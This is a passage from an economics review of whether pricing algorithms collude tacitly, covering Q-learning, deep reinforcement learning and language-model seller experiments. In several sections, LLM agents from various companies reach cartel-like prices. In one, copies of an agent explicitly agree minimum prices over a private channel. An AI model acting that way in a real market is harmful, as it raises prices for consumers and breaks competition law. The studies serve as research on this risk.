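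These results fit a satisficing account better than those of Calvano and colleagues, whose memoryless sellers priced almost competitively. The designs differ in several ways, including how the agents explore. Waltman and Kaymak used Boltzmann exploration. They proved that if two memoryless firms choose between the competitive output and one particular kind of lower output, they will spend nearly all their time at the lower one as exploration becomes rare.

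With a fixed exploration rate, the competitive state would be harder to leave than the low-output state, as in Xu and Zhao's theorem, because leaving it requires both firms to experiment in the same round. Under Boltzmann exploration, the probability that a firm experiments falls exponentially with the gap between its two estimates. In this market the gap is more than twice as large in the low-output state, so one firm experimenting there is rarer than both firms experimenting at once in the competitive state. The learning rate must also be high enough for a single round of low output by both firms to change both firms' preferences. In the simulations with two firms, cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.05 lowered the profit index from 0.74 to 0.31.

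### Sellers that take turns

Competing programs may not reprice at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore let two Q-learners change their prices in turn, each responding only to the rival's current price. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Demand is 1 − p, so joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5, which earns each seller 0.125 a round.

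With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive level. In 241 of those runs, the sellers charged exactly the price that maximizes their joint profit. Klein's demanding benchmark for competition is a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back up, which earns each about 0.061 a round. The benchmark is not a constant price close to cost because patient sellers that take turns setting prices would not stay there. Either could gain by raising its price and waiting to be undercut.

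With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium, and most ended in similar cycles. Average profits still exceeded the benchmark, but the sellers shared them unequally. The same seller always made the costly jump back to a high price, while its rival waited and undercut it. The rival's strategy was usually a best reply. The seller that made the jumps could have earned more with a different strategy, so its behaviour had settled without being optimal.

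### When demand changes

In the random-demand simulations of Calvano and colleagues, sellers set prices without observing the state of demand. In Ye's *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), sellers observe it first. Two Q-learners sell an identical product, and demand in each round is high or low with equal probability. Undercutting brings a larger immediate gain when demand is high, because there are more customers to win.

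Sellers with a high discount factor mostly learned to charge the same price whether demand was high or low, and they earned more than competitive profits. With a medium discount factor, they typically charged less when demand was high, often close to the competitive price, and kept prices relatively high when demand was low. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner had predicted this pattern in 1986 for fully rational firms that are too impatient to resist undercutting in a boom.

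An aspiration rule does not obviously explain this pattern. High demand makes a high price more profitable for both sellers, so a seller with a fixed aspiration would be more satisfied with it. The greater profit from undercutting would matter only after a seller had tried it. Ye's less patient sellers seem to have learned that high prices do not last through a boom, which is better evidence of maximising than a high average price would be.

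The pattern also required both sellers to see demand. When only one did, the other responded to that seller's low prices in booms as it would to any undercut, and prices ended up low whether demand was high or low.

Whether sellers profit from knowing demand depends on how patient they are. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) compares Q-learners that see the state of demand with Q-learners that do not, including in a version of the standard market with 11 prices. It reports that seeing demand raises profits when discount factors are low (impatient sellers) and lowers them when discount factors are high (patient sellers).

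### Learners that generalise

A Q-learner that stores its estimates in a table learns slowly because each round corrects only one of them. Earning a profit at a price of 1.70 doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) applies a method of this kind, soft actor-critic, to the standard market. One network, the critic, estimates the value of any price after any pair of previous prices. Another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose prices. The method also requires the seller to keep some randomness in its prices, but lets it experiment less where one price is clearly best. Frick's sellers maximise average profit, so they need no discount factor. This avoids a problem with short rounds.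 If prices change hourly, a discount factor of 0.95 makes a profit earned 24 hours from now worth only 29 per cent of the same profit today.

Some of these sellers reached collusive outcomes within 50,000 rounds, compared with roughly a million for Q-learners, but their prices were much lower. Over 100 runs, the profit index averaged about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Frick puts the index at 0.4 for sellers that price at random, so a high index alone would be poor evidence of coordination here.

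Frick also forced one seller to undercut for a single round, and in 36 per cent of these tests the undercut did not raise that seller's profit. That share was already 41 per cent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so it does not measure collusion by itself either. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a per cent. With three sellers, the average index was about 0.25.

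Other deep methods give different results. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning with two of them, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They used three duopoly markets:

- one in which all customers buy the cheaper of two identical products
- one that adds a limit on how much each seller can produce
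- one with the same form of demand as the standard market

Collusion depended on the sellers' learning algorithm. Tabular Q-learners tended to charge higher and more varied prices, and those with higher learning rates earned more than slower-learning rivals. DQN and PPO sellers generally ended closer to the competitive price, and high prices were even less likely when a DQN seller competed with a PPO seller.

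Studies of the same algorithm can reach different results. In a side experiment, Frick found that PPO reached a profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds, whereas Deng and colleagues found it generally competitive. Frick's PPO sellers charged high prices regardless of what their rival did and had not learned to punish it. This looks more like a failure to discover undercutting than like deterrence, although PPO has no aspiration level that a high price could satisfy.

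### Years of learning

How long these learners would take in a real market depends on the length of a round, which must give customers time to respond and the seller time to observe its profit. If prices change hourly, Frick's 50,000 rounds would take about six years, and the 850,000 rounds in the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range would take 97 years. With five-minute rounds, the 850,000 rounds would take eight years. Few markets stay the same for that long. Entry and exit reduced profits most in the standard market.

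Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. They tested how far such training carries over by pairing each trained seller with a new trained partner and switching exploration off. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so the sellers had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. But the index recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The objection that learning takes too long may not apply to financial markets, where millions of trades can take place within days, but these markets work differently from the simulated one.

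These simulations mostly leave out conditions that even a fast learner would face. The markets contain two to six sellers, usually with identical costs and the same learning method. Calvano and colleagues varied most features one at a time, so their results do not show how several complications would combine. They also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs. If a seller cuts its price because its costs have fallen, a rival that cannot see those costs cannot directly tell whether the seller is trying to undercut it, and may start a price war by mistake.

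Firms also choose their pricing software, a choice Frick takes as given. When Deng and colleagues matched trained Q-learners against deep learners, the deep learners soon earned more. A firm losing money this way would have reason to replace its Q-learner, perhaps well before it had finished learning.

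## Whether high prices are enforced or only never tested

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation otherwise. They call it spurious if the sellers are merely missing a chance to earn more, and only this kind resembles satisficing.

### The forced undercut

In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues tested for retaliation among sellers that had finished learning. They made one seller cut its price for a single round, choosing the most profitable price given its rival's last one, and then let both go back to their learned strategies. On average over 1,000 sessions, the rival cut its own price in the next round and prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and cost the seller an average of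 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

The retaliation was mild. When one seller undercut a shared price of 1.78, its rival typically cut its own price to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.473. The size of the undercut made almost no difference to this response. No pair learned to punish forever, since a single experiment would have trapped it in a price war.

They also saw signs of punishment in how sellers responded to small undercuts. In the next round, both sellers charged even less than the undercutter had. A system simply returning to its earlier prices would not be expected to move further away from them first. Across the learning and exploration rates they tried, harsher retaliation went with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

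The simulation exposes each seller's whole strategy, which also makes it possible to calculate how much a seller lost by not choosing the best price against its rival. The loss averaged 0.2 per cent at the prices the sellers had settled on and 1.8 per cent over all 225 possible situations. By this measure, about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium at the settled prices.

The 2023 paper compares settings where punishment can work with settings where it cannot. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers pay up to 2. Later retaliation cannot restrain sellers that have no memory or care only about current profit. Calvano and colleagues found that such sellers priced competitively if they explored at random. Those without memory almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Patient sellers with memory earned more than 80 per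 cent of the monopoly profit and retaliated when a rival was forced to undercut them.

The result changed when sellers started with inflated estimates instead of exploring at random, as in the 2020 variant whose sellers colluded almost perfectly. These sellers charged high prices even without memory or patience, and in those cases they did not retaliate. This kind of search most resembles a satisficer's, and it produced the clearest case of collusion without enforcement.

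### Price wars that deter nothing

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price rises, like price cuts, set off price wars. A seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, so punishing the rise does nothing to protect high prices. They also found that sellers can settle on outcomes worse for them than the competitive one and punish departures from those outcomes. Calvano and colleagues reply that the collusion can still be genuine, since a grim trigger strategy also reacts to price rises, but they find it puzzling that sellers would learn this by trial and error.

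Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, the competitive and the joint-profit one. That leaves 256 pairs of strategies, few enough to check every one for equilibrium. In 1,000 simulations, 41 per cent of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 per cent learned grim trigger, and 3.6 per cent always charged the low price. The other 53 per cent did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a good part of the high pricing came from pairs that were not in equilibrium.

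Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-undercut test without being in equilibrium. Sellers A and B each charge the low price only after a round in which A undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to undercut, both charge the low price in the next round and return to the high price in the round after that. In this market, A loses money overall from undercutting whenever its discount factor exceeds 0.27. But A never responds when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price permanently and earn 9 per cent more. Forcing B to undercut would have revealed A's failure to respond. They conclude that a sound test must include permanent price changes as well as one-round cuts.

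Some learned punishment strategies are equilibria. Win-stay, lose-shift is one in this two-price market, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in another simplified market also learned it.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

With 15 prices there are too many strategies to enumerate, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues, switched off learning and exploration, and examined each pair's final tables. The average price index was 0.668. When one seller was forced to undercut, the familiar pattern followed. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, it raised immediate profit by 0.035 and reduced discounted later profit by 0.208.

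They then forced one seller to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and both then returned as before. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding on a large scale.

The sellers' return follows from how prices move once the tables are fixed. Each pair of last prices leads to exactly one next pair, and there are only 225 pairs, so prices must eventually settle at one constant pair or in a repeating cycle, either of which is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 markets (89 per cent), all 225 starting points led to the same attractor, so prices in these markets return to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it to mean that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

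To see how much of this comes from learning, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points leading to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that return after a forced undercut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

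Random tables return in 70 per cent of trials, so a return is weak evidence of punishment, but it is not evidence against punishment either. Two sellers that play win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price market also have a single attractor, because every pair of prices leads back to joint high prices within two rounds. Their punishment can still be a deterrent. The two readings differ in whether a seller could profit by departing from its strategy.

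Two of the other tests provide weaker evidence. In one, each seller faced a scripted partner that charged a cooperative price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 per cent undercut this partner within four rounds and never cooperated with it again. They clearly had no general understanding of punishment. But a seller trained with one rival has little experience of any other pattern of play, so the result is little evidence of what it had learned about that rival.

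In the other, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each seller's responses to its rival's price with the most profitable single-round replies. The average rank correlation was 0.18. A strict trigger strategy, which charges the competitive price after every rival price except the agreed one, would also score below 0.2 if the agreed price were 1.78, so a low score is not evidence that punishment is absent. The table format does allow punishment, since they wrote working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size.

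### New partners

A seller that had learned a general strategy of rewarding cooperation and punishing undercuts could use it with any similar seller. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this in a version of the market with 20 prices. Training produced profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87. They then switched learning off and paired sellers from training runs that differed only in their random draws. Profits fell to the competitive level on average and did not recover however long the sellers played.

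They attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a program learns details of its training conditions that do not hold elsewhere. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price could respond quite differently to the same undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same with 15 prices. Over 2,000 new pairings, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price, because the sellers had learned different ways of returning to it.

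This rules out the idea that each seller carries a collusive strategy from market to market. It doesn't settle whether the original prices were enforced, because a threat can deter the rival it developed against and have no effect on anyone else.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained sellers that could remember only their own last price. Once learning is turned off, such a seller cannot respond to an undercut because it has no record of the rival's price. In some versions of the market, mostly those with higher costs, these sellers still learned to charge high prices, and they kept them with new partners more successfully than sellers that could punish an undercut.

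### One undercut or a whole plan

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso test deterrence most directly by holding the rival's final table fixed and calculating the most profitable strategy against it. Unlike the forced undercut, this strategy can depart from the settled price for any number of rounds, and it accounts for every response by the rival. It raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, with a median of 16.2 and a maximum of 93.7. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

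A single undercut can lose money even when a longer departure from the high price would gain. Suppose that in the two-price market of the earlier sections, one seller has learned to always charge the high price, and its rival charges the low price only in the round after being undercut. An experimenter forces the first seller to undercut once. It earns 5, then returns to the high price while the rival charges the low one, and earns 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, those two rounds are worth 5, compared with 5.7 for two rounds of joint high prices. The undercut loses money because the seller's learned strategy responds badly to the rival's low price. If the seller kept charging the low price, it would alternate between earning 5 and 1, worth about 31 in total, compared with 30 for staying high.

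The same distinction may reconcile the 17.5 per cent with the tiny losses that Calvano and colleagues report. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read those losses as what a seller misses by not making a one-time change before continuing as before. Such losses can add up over a plan with many steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights on all rounds sum to 20, so a plan that gained 1.8 per cent at every step would gain about 36 per cent in total.

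Part of the gap comes from incomplete training. The main population trained for a fixed 2 million rounds with regular restarts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five further pairs until their strategies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done. A one-round undercut was unprofitable in all five, but the best strategy still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but they make it unlikely that the restarts alone produced it.

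The sellers don't discover the profitable plans because they do most of their experimenting early, when their rival is also pricing largely at random. By the time the rival has settled, experiments are rare and prices stay close to a few pairs. Q-learning can combine steps tried on different occasions into a plan, but it has to try each step against the rival's settled behaviour. For other pairs of prices, the tables keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of trials.

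Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expected finer price lists to weaken coordination by spreading the same experience over more situations. The average index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The last two figures probably show sellers that had barely learned. With 200 prices, a seller's table holds 8 million estimates, and in 2 million rounds the seller can update at most a quarter of them. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best reply to a rival pricing at random is about 1.583. A seller following the standard starting estimates would choose this price, which gives an index of 0.24. On the finest lists, nearly every pair ended at that same level.

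### Punishment in a stronger algorithm

Frick's neural-network sellers provide better evidence of enforcement, at least in some runs. Of the one-round undercuts that were unprofitable, 83 per cent were also unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five rounds, and the rest gained only hundredths of a per cent. The retaliation lasted about one round, and then the sellers matched each other's prices as they raised them again.

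In a run that Frick examined closely, prices returned to a high level after a small departure but settled near the competitive price after a large one. A response that depends on the size of the departure looks more like punishment than the uniform return of most tabular Q-learners. However, Frick repeated one fixed price instead of calculating the best plan against the rival, so the tests could have missed a gain like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. Even undercutting for one round was profitable in most of Frick's tests.

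### How far "good enough" fits

For tabular Q-learners in the standard market, whether high prices are enforced depends on the deviation. Retaliation makes a single undercut unprofitable in more than nine pairs out of ten, so keeping the high price is better than undercutting once, and satisficing is the wrong description. The price is not enforced against longer deviations and lasts only because the learners don't try them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest the term self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything it observes and untested about everything else. "Good enough and never re-examined" describes this well, provided that "good enough" means only that no other action has a higher estimated value in the table.

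A satisficer also resumes its search when results disappoint. The frozen sellers in the audits cannot do this, because they look up each price in a table using only the last two prices, not profit. Sellers that keep learning without exploring come closer to satisficing. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers under these conditions, the sellers at first kept trying prices that had worked before, then dropped them as results disappointed, until profits recovered. Eschenbaum and colleagues saw a similar recovery. These sellers resumed searching after poor results and stopped when results were acceptable, but they had no aspiration level.

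The description of high prices as untested also fits better when sellers have more alternatives to overlook. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, about 47 per cent of pairs reached an equilibrium, where neither seller could have earned more by following a different pricing plan of any length. With 15 prices, only one pair in 1,024 reached one.

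## Language-model agents as sellers

A Q-learner has to undercut its rival to find out what undercutting earns. A seller that runs on a large language model may have expectations about this before the first round, because its training text probably included discussions of price wars and cartels. In most pricing experiments, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its prompt, the text it receives before each decision. The prompt lists past prices and profits and often includes the agent's earlier notes. Two such agents can therefore arrive at a high price with little or no trial and error.

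### GPT-4 in the standard market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It explained its reasoning, wrote down plans and insights for the next round and set a price. Fish and colleagues told each agent its unit cost and asked it to maximise long-run profit. They did not reveal the demand function, mention that the rival was also a program, or suggest coordinating or retaliating.

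They compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In both, they asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second prompt charged 1.689 on average, a price index of 0.48. Agents with the first prompt charged considerably more, sometimes above the joint-profit price of 1.925, and their combined profit was close to the maximum. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt in 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, an index of 0.70.

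When asked, the agents with the first prompt already answered that a lower price sells more, so that hint does not explain the difference. Fish and colleagues suggest fear of price wars as an explanation. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affect prices, they reset runs to an early round, erased an agent's insights and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the insights cannot explain both changes.

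The written plans therefore influence prices, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices, and fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars. The topic most associated with the first prompt was keeping prices within the same profitable range, which a satisficer might also write about.

### Do the agents punish undercutting?

Fish and colleagues also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower. They consider this consistent with a punishment scheme. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, object that even a seller interested only in current profit matches 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut, because its own most profitable price falls too. They reproduced the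 correlation with a language model told that only the current round counted.

Their own test is a version of the forced undercut. They copy a running market, make one seller in the copy cut its price by 10 per cent for one round, and compare the rival's next price with its price in the original. Of nine models that they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched only 37 per cent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. These sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at the end of two of them.

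Other models wrote about price wars but never engaged in one. Tran and Yu attribute many of the models' high prices to anchoring, in which an agent settles on a number for reasons unrelated to the market. They multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should not change the price index if sellers are in equilibrium. With one of their prompts, the index changed for six of seven agents.

### Four sellers, four models

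When an agent using Fish and colleagues' first prompt competed with one using their second, the first agent charged more and earned less. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied this kind of imbalance between models from different companies. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek. Lee chose each company's cheapest model and set its step-by-step reasoning to the minimum.

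Four firms competed for 200 rounds in the same kind of market as before. With four firms, each earns about 0.08 a round at the competitive price of 1.33 and about 0.20 at the joint-profit price of 2.05. The temptation to undercut is strong, because a firm that charges 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and its own latest plan and insight, each at most 40 words long. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, measured the last 50 rounds of each run, and counted a run as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

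| Firms in the market | Average profit index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
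| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude firms usually settled on a common price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half ended higher. The index for four GPT firms was negative because their prices drifted so far above the joint-profit level in 14 of the 20 runs that they lost most of their customers, not because they competed. This result applies to a small GPT model with minimal reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 behaved differently in experiments by Fish and colleagues.

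Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that was not statistically significant. Markets with two Gemini firms were more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, while the other mixed markets were less collusive. After correction for multiple tests, only the lower collusion in the market with one of each model remained significant, and only on one of two tests. GPT had a much clearer effect on stability. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs that included GPT firms and in 102 of 120 that did not.

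Gemini and Claude, when paired with each other, reached the highest index of all, although they come from different companies. Trained Q-learners, by contrast, mostly failed to keep their prices high when they met an unfamiliar partner.

### Who leads and who gains

Lee attributes much of the pattern to where prices start and when they stop moving. Gemini firms opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then barely changed them. Because Gemini starts highest, a market with two Gemini firms tends to settle at a higher price.

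The model that keeps prices high earns less than a rival that undercuts it. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, but Lee's figures for that market show Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

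Such gaps last because the undercut firm seldom reacts. After round 30, Gemini firms lowered their price in the round after a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time and Claude firms only 18 per cent, down from about half the time for both in the first 30 rounds. Economists call a similar pattern price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and the others sell more by charging slightly less.

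### Coordination among copies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which makes them an ordinary cartel rather than a case of tacit coordination. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings, which Anthropic also calls collusion. Anthropic gives no price levels or number of runs for this game, though, and competition can also produce identical prices.

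Anthropic thinks a more general cause is that agents running on the same model are similar. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. Copies of a model can also choose the same price without learning from each other, as Lee's Gemini and Claude firms did in the first round. But similarity does not always help the agents. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, they adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

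### What the agents get to see

The prices that language-model agents set depend heavily on what their prompts contain. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two ways of using language models in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers. When both agents saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, and set a price every round, they kept prices high. When each agent saw only a summary of its own results and chose a mix of prices to draw from for the next 25 or 50 rounds, the pair moved close to the competitive price.

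Further tests in the standard market suggest that the information an agent receives affects prices more than the way it sets them. When agents could choose a mix of prices but still saw everything, prices stayed near the joint-profit level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price index. Combining all the changes, with a new decision only every 50 rounds, reduced it to 0.13. Bichler and colleagues ran each version only five times and results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

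Agents that saw everything often wrote about how their rival would respond, and some turned down a profitable undercut because they expected it to lower the rival's future prices. Agents that saw only summaries wrote mainly about which prices had earned well. Bichler and colleagues could reproduce the second group's behaviour with a simple search rule:

- Keep much of the previous mix of prices.
- Give more weight to prices that have recently been profitable.
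- Rarely try prices above the current range.

In simulations, this rule came closer to the agents' final prices than any of the alternatives tested. Like satisficing, it tends to avoid change, but it has no aspiration level. The rule also included a penalty on prices that had recently failed, but the best-fitting penalty was close to zero. The agents that used their own profits to search for a price ended near the competitive price, while those that reasoned about their rival kept prices high. The opposite result would be more likely if satisficing were the main reason for high prices among language-model agents.

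### What would count as satisficing?

A satisficing seller would keep its price and seldom try undercutting while its profit was acceptable, even after conditions changed. It would search again only when profit fell below its aspiration level. None of these experiments tests for this combination or measures an aspiration level.

Lee's record of price changes comes closest to evidence of satisficing. After round 30, Claude firms changed their price in 3 per cent of rounds and Gemini firms in 8 per cent, and at least a third of the firms of each model never changed it again. This matches the first half of the rule, which is to keep a price while profit is satisfactory. But Lee recorded how firms reacted to undercuts, not to falls in profit, and a small undercut barely affects profit. If all four firms charge 2.05 and one cuts its price by a cent, the others lose less than 1 per cent of their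 profit, and the agents' tables would show a profit of 0.20 both before and after. A firm that kept its price after an undercut may have been satisfied with its profit, or its rival's price may not have influenced its decision.

These agents may be judging outcomes by something other than profit. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed well above the joint-profit level. If all four firms charge Gemini's opening price of 3.00, each earns only 0.034, less than half the competitive profit. Yet some agents described such an outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Gemini and Claude firms used some form of the word "stable" in their notes in about four rounds out of five. The notes may not reveal what drives the agents' decisions, but if the agents value a steady price for its own sake, they are not satisficing on profit.

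*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares how language models and people respond to wins and losses in rock-paper-scissors. After a loss, many models made the same kind of switch, often more than 60 per cent of the time. People varied more, with some following win-stay, lose-shift and others doing the reverse. But one player's gain is the other's loss in this game, so it cannot show whether such habits lead to coordination.

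Tran and Yu show that agents can keep prices high when they rarely try alternatives. Unlike the other experimenters, they also changed the weights of some small models by reinforcement learning in the pricing game. One model learned to keep prices high while training against a rival that copied its last price. When it met a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither responded to a 10 per cent price cut, so either could have gained by undercutting. This resembles the Q-learners' "good enough and never re-examined" pattern, although the model learned by adjusting towards higher profit, not by comparing profit with an aspiration level.

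The same model also trained against a rival that regularly undercut it and would stop only after a costly price war. Starting a war would have been profitable, but in each of nine training runs the model tried it no more than 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances and never learned to do it. Instead, it learned to match the rival's cuts. In four of the nine runs, this made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable when two copies of the model competed. Prices and profits in those four runs were almost exactly the same as for the pair that never responded. Q-learners that tried every price discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience.

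*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that coordination between language-model agents in non-market settings can outlast the incentive that produced it, and that it depends on the agents' memory of their past dealings. A pilot with two sellers could not distinguish such persistence from inertia, because new agents did not start out pricing competitively.

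## Evidence from people in the laboratory and from fuel markets

Aspiration models assume that agents know little beyond their own payoffs, and experimenters can impose the same limit on people. The simplest case is a game called mutual fate control, in which each of two players either rewards the other or gives nothing, and a player's payoff depends only on the other's choice. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift reach mutual reward within two rounds from any start, by the same steps that return sellers in the two-price market to the high price. *Learning under minimal information* (Mitropoulos, 2000) notes that earlier experiments by psychologists showed some tendency towards this outcome. A modified form of win-stay, lose-shift predicts it, but reinforcement learning does not. However, players in this game can never gain by exploiting their partner, whereas the chance of such a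 gain is the main obstacle to coordination in a market.

### Trial and error

*Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1998) studies firms that choose how much to produce and know nothing about demand, costs or their rivals. Each firm changes its output by one small step per round, continuing in the same direction if the last change raised its profit and reversing if profit fell.

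Suppose that two firms each produce 0.33, roughly the Nash quantity, and that each unit earns 1 minus their total output. Each firm earns 0.112. If both happen to cut output by 0.01, each earns 0.115 and cuts again. They keep cutting until each produces 0.25, where joint profit peaks and each earns 0.125. The next cut lowers their profits, so both start raising output, and from then on they move back and forth between 0.24 and 0.26.

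Firms that start by changing output in opposite directions soon move in the same direction. If one raises output while the other lowers it by the same amount, the price stays the same, so the first earns more and the second earns less. The second then reverses, and both raise output. Huck and colleagues prove that two such firms, with rare random reversals, end up close to an outcome where neither could earn more without the other earning less. If their costs are identical, this outcome maximizes their joint profit. In simulations, the result held for up to ten firms.

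The rule resembles satisficing because it compares each profit with a standard, the previous round's profit. But a satisficer stops searching after a success, whereas these firms keep changing their output. The result also depends on firms moving at the same time. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) point out in *From Imitation to Collusion* that firms that move in turn reach the Nash outcome instead, because each then sees only the effect of its own change.

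In an earlier laboratory experiment by Huck and colleagues, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 80 per cent of subjects' choices, but total output was nowhere near the collusive level. Subjects mostly moved by more than one step, and the theory requires everyone to follow the rule. The 80 per cent figure is not an independent test of the rule, because these results led Huck and colleagues to study it.

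### 1,200 rounds without the payoff function

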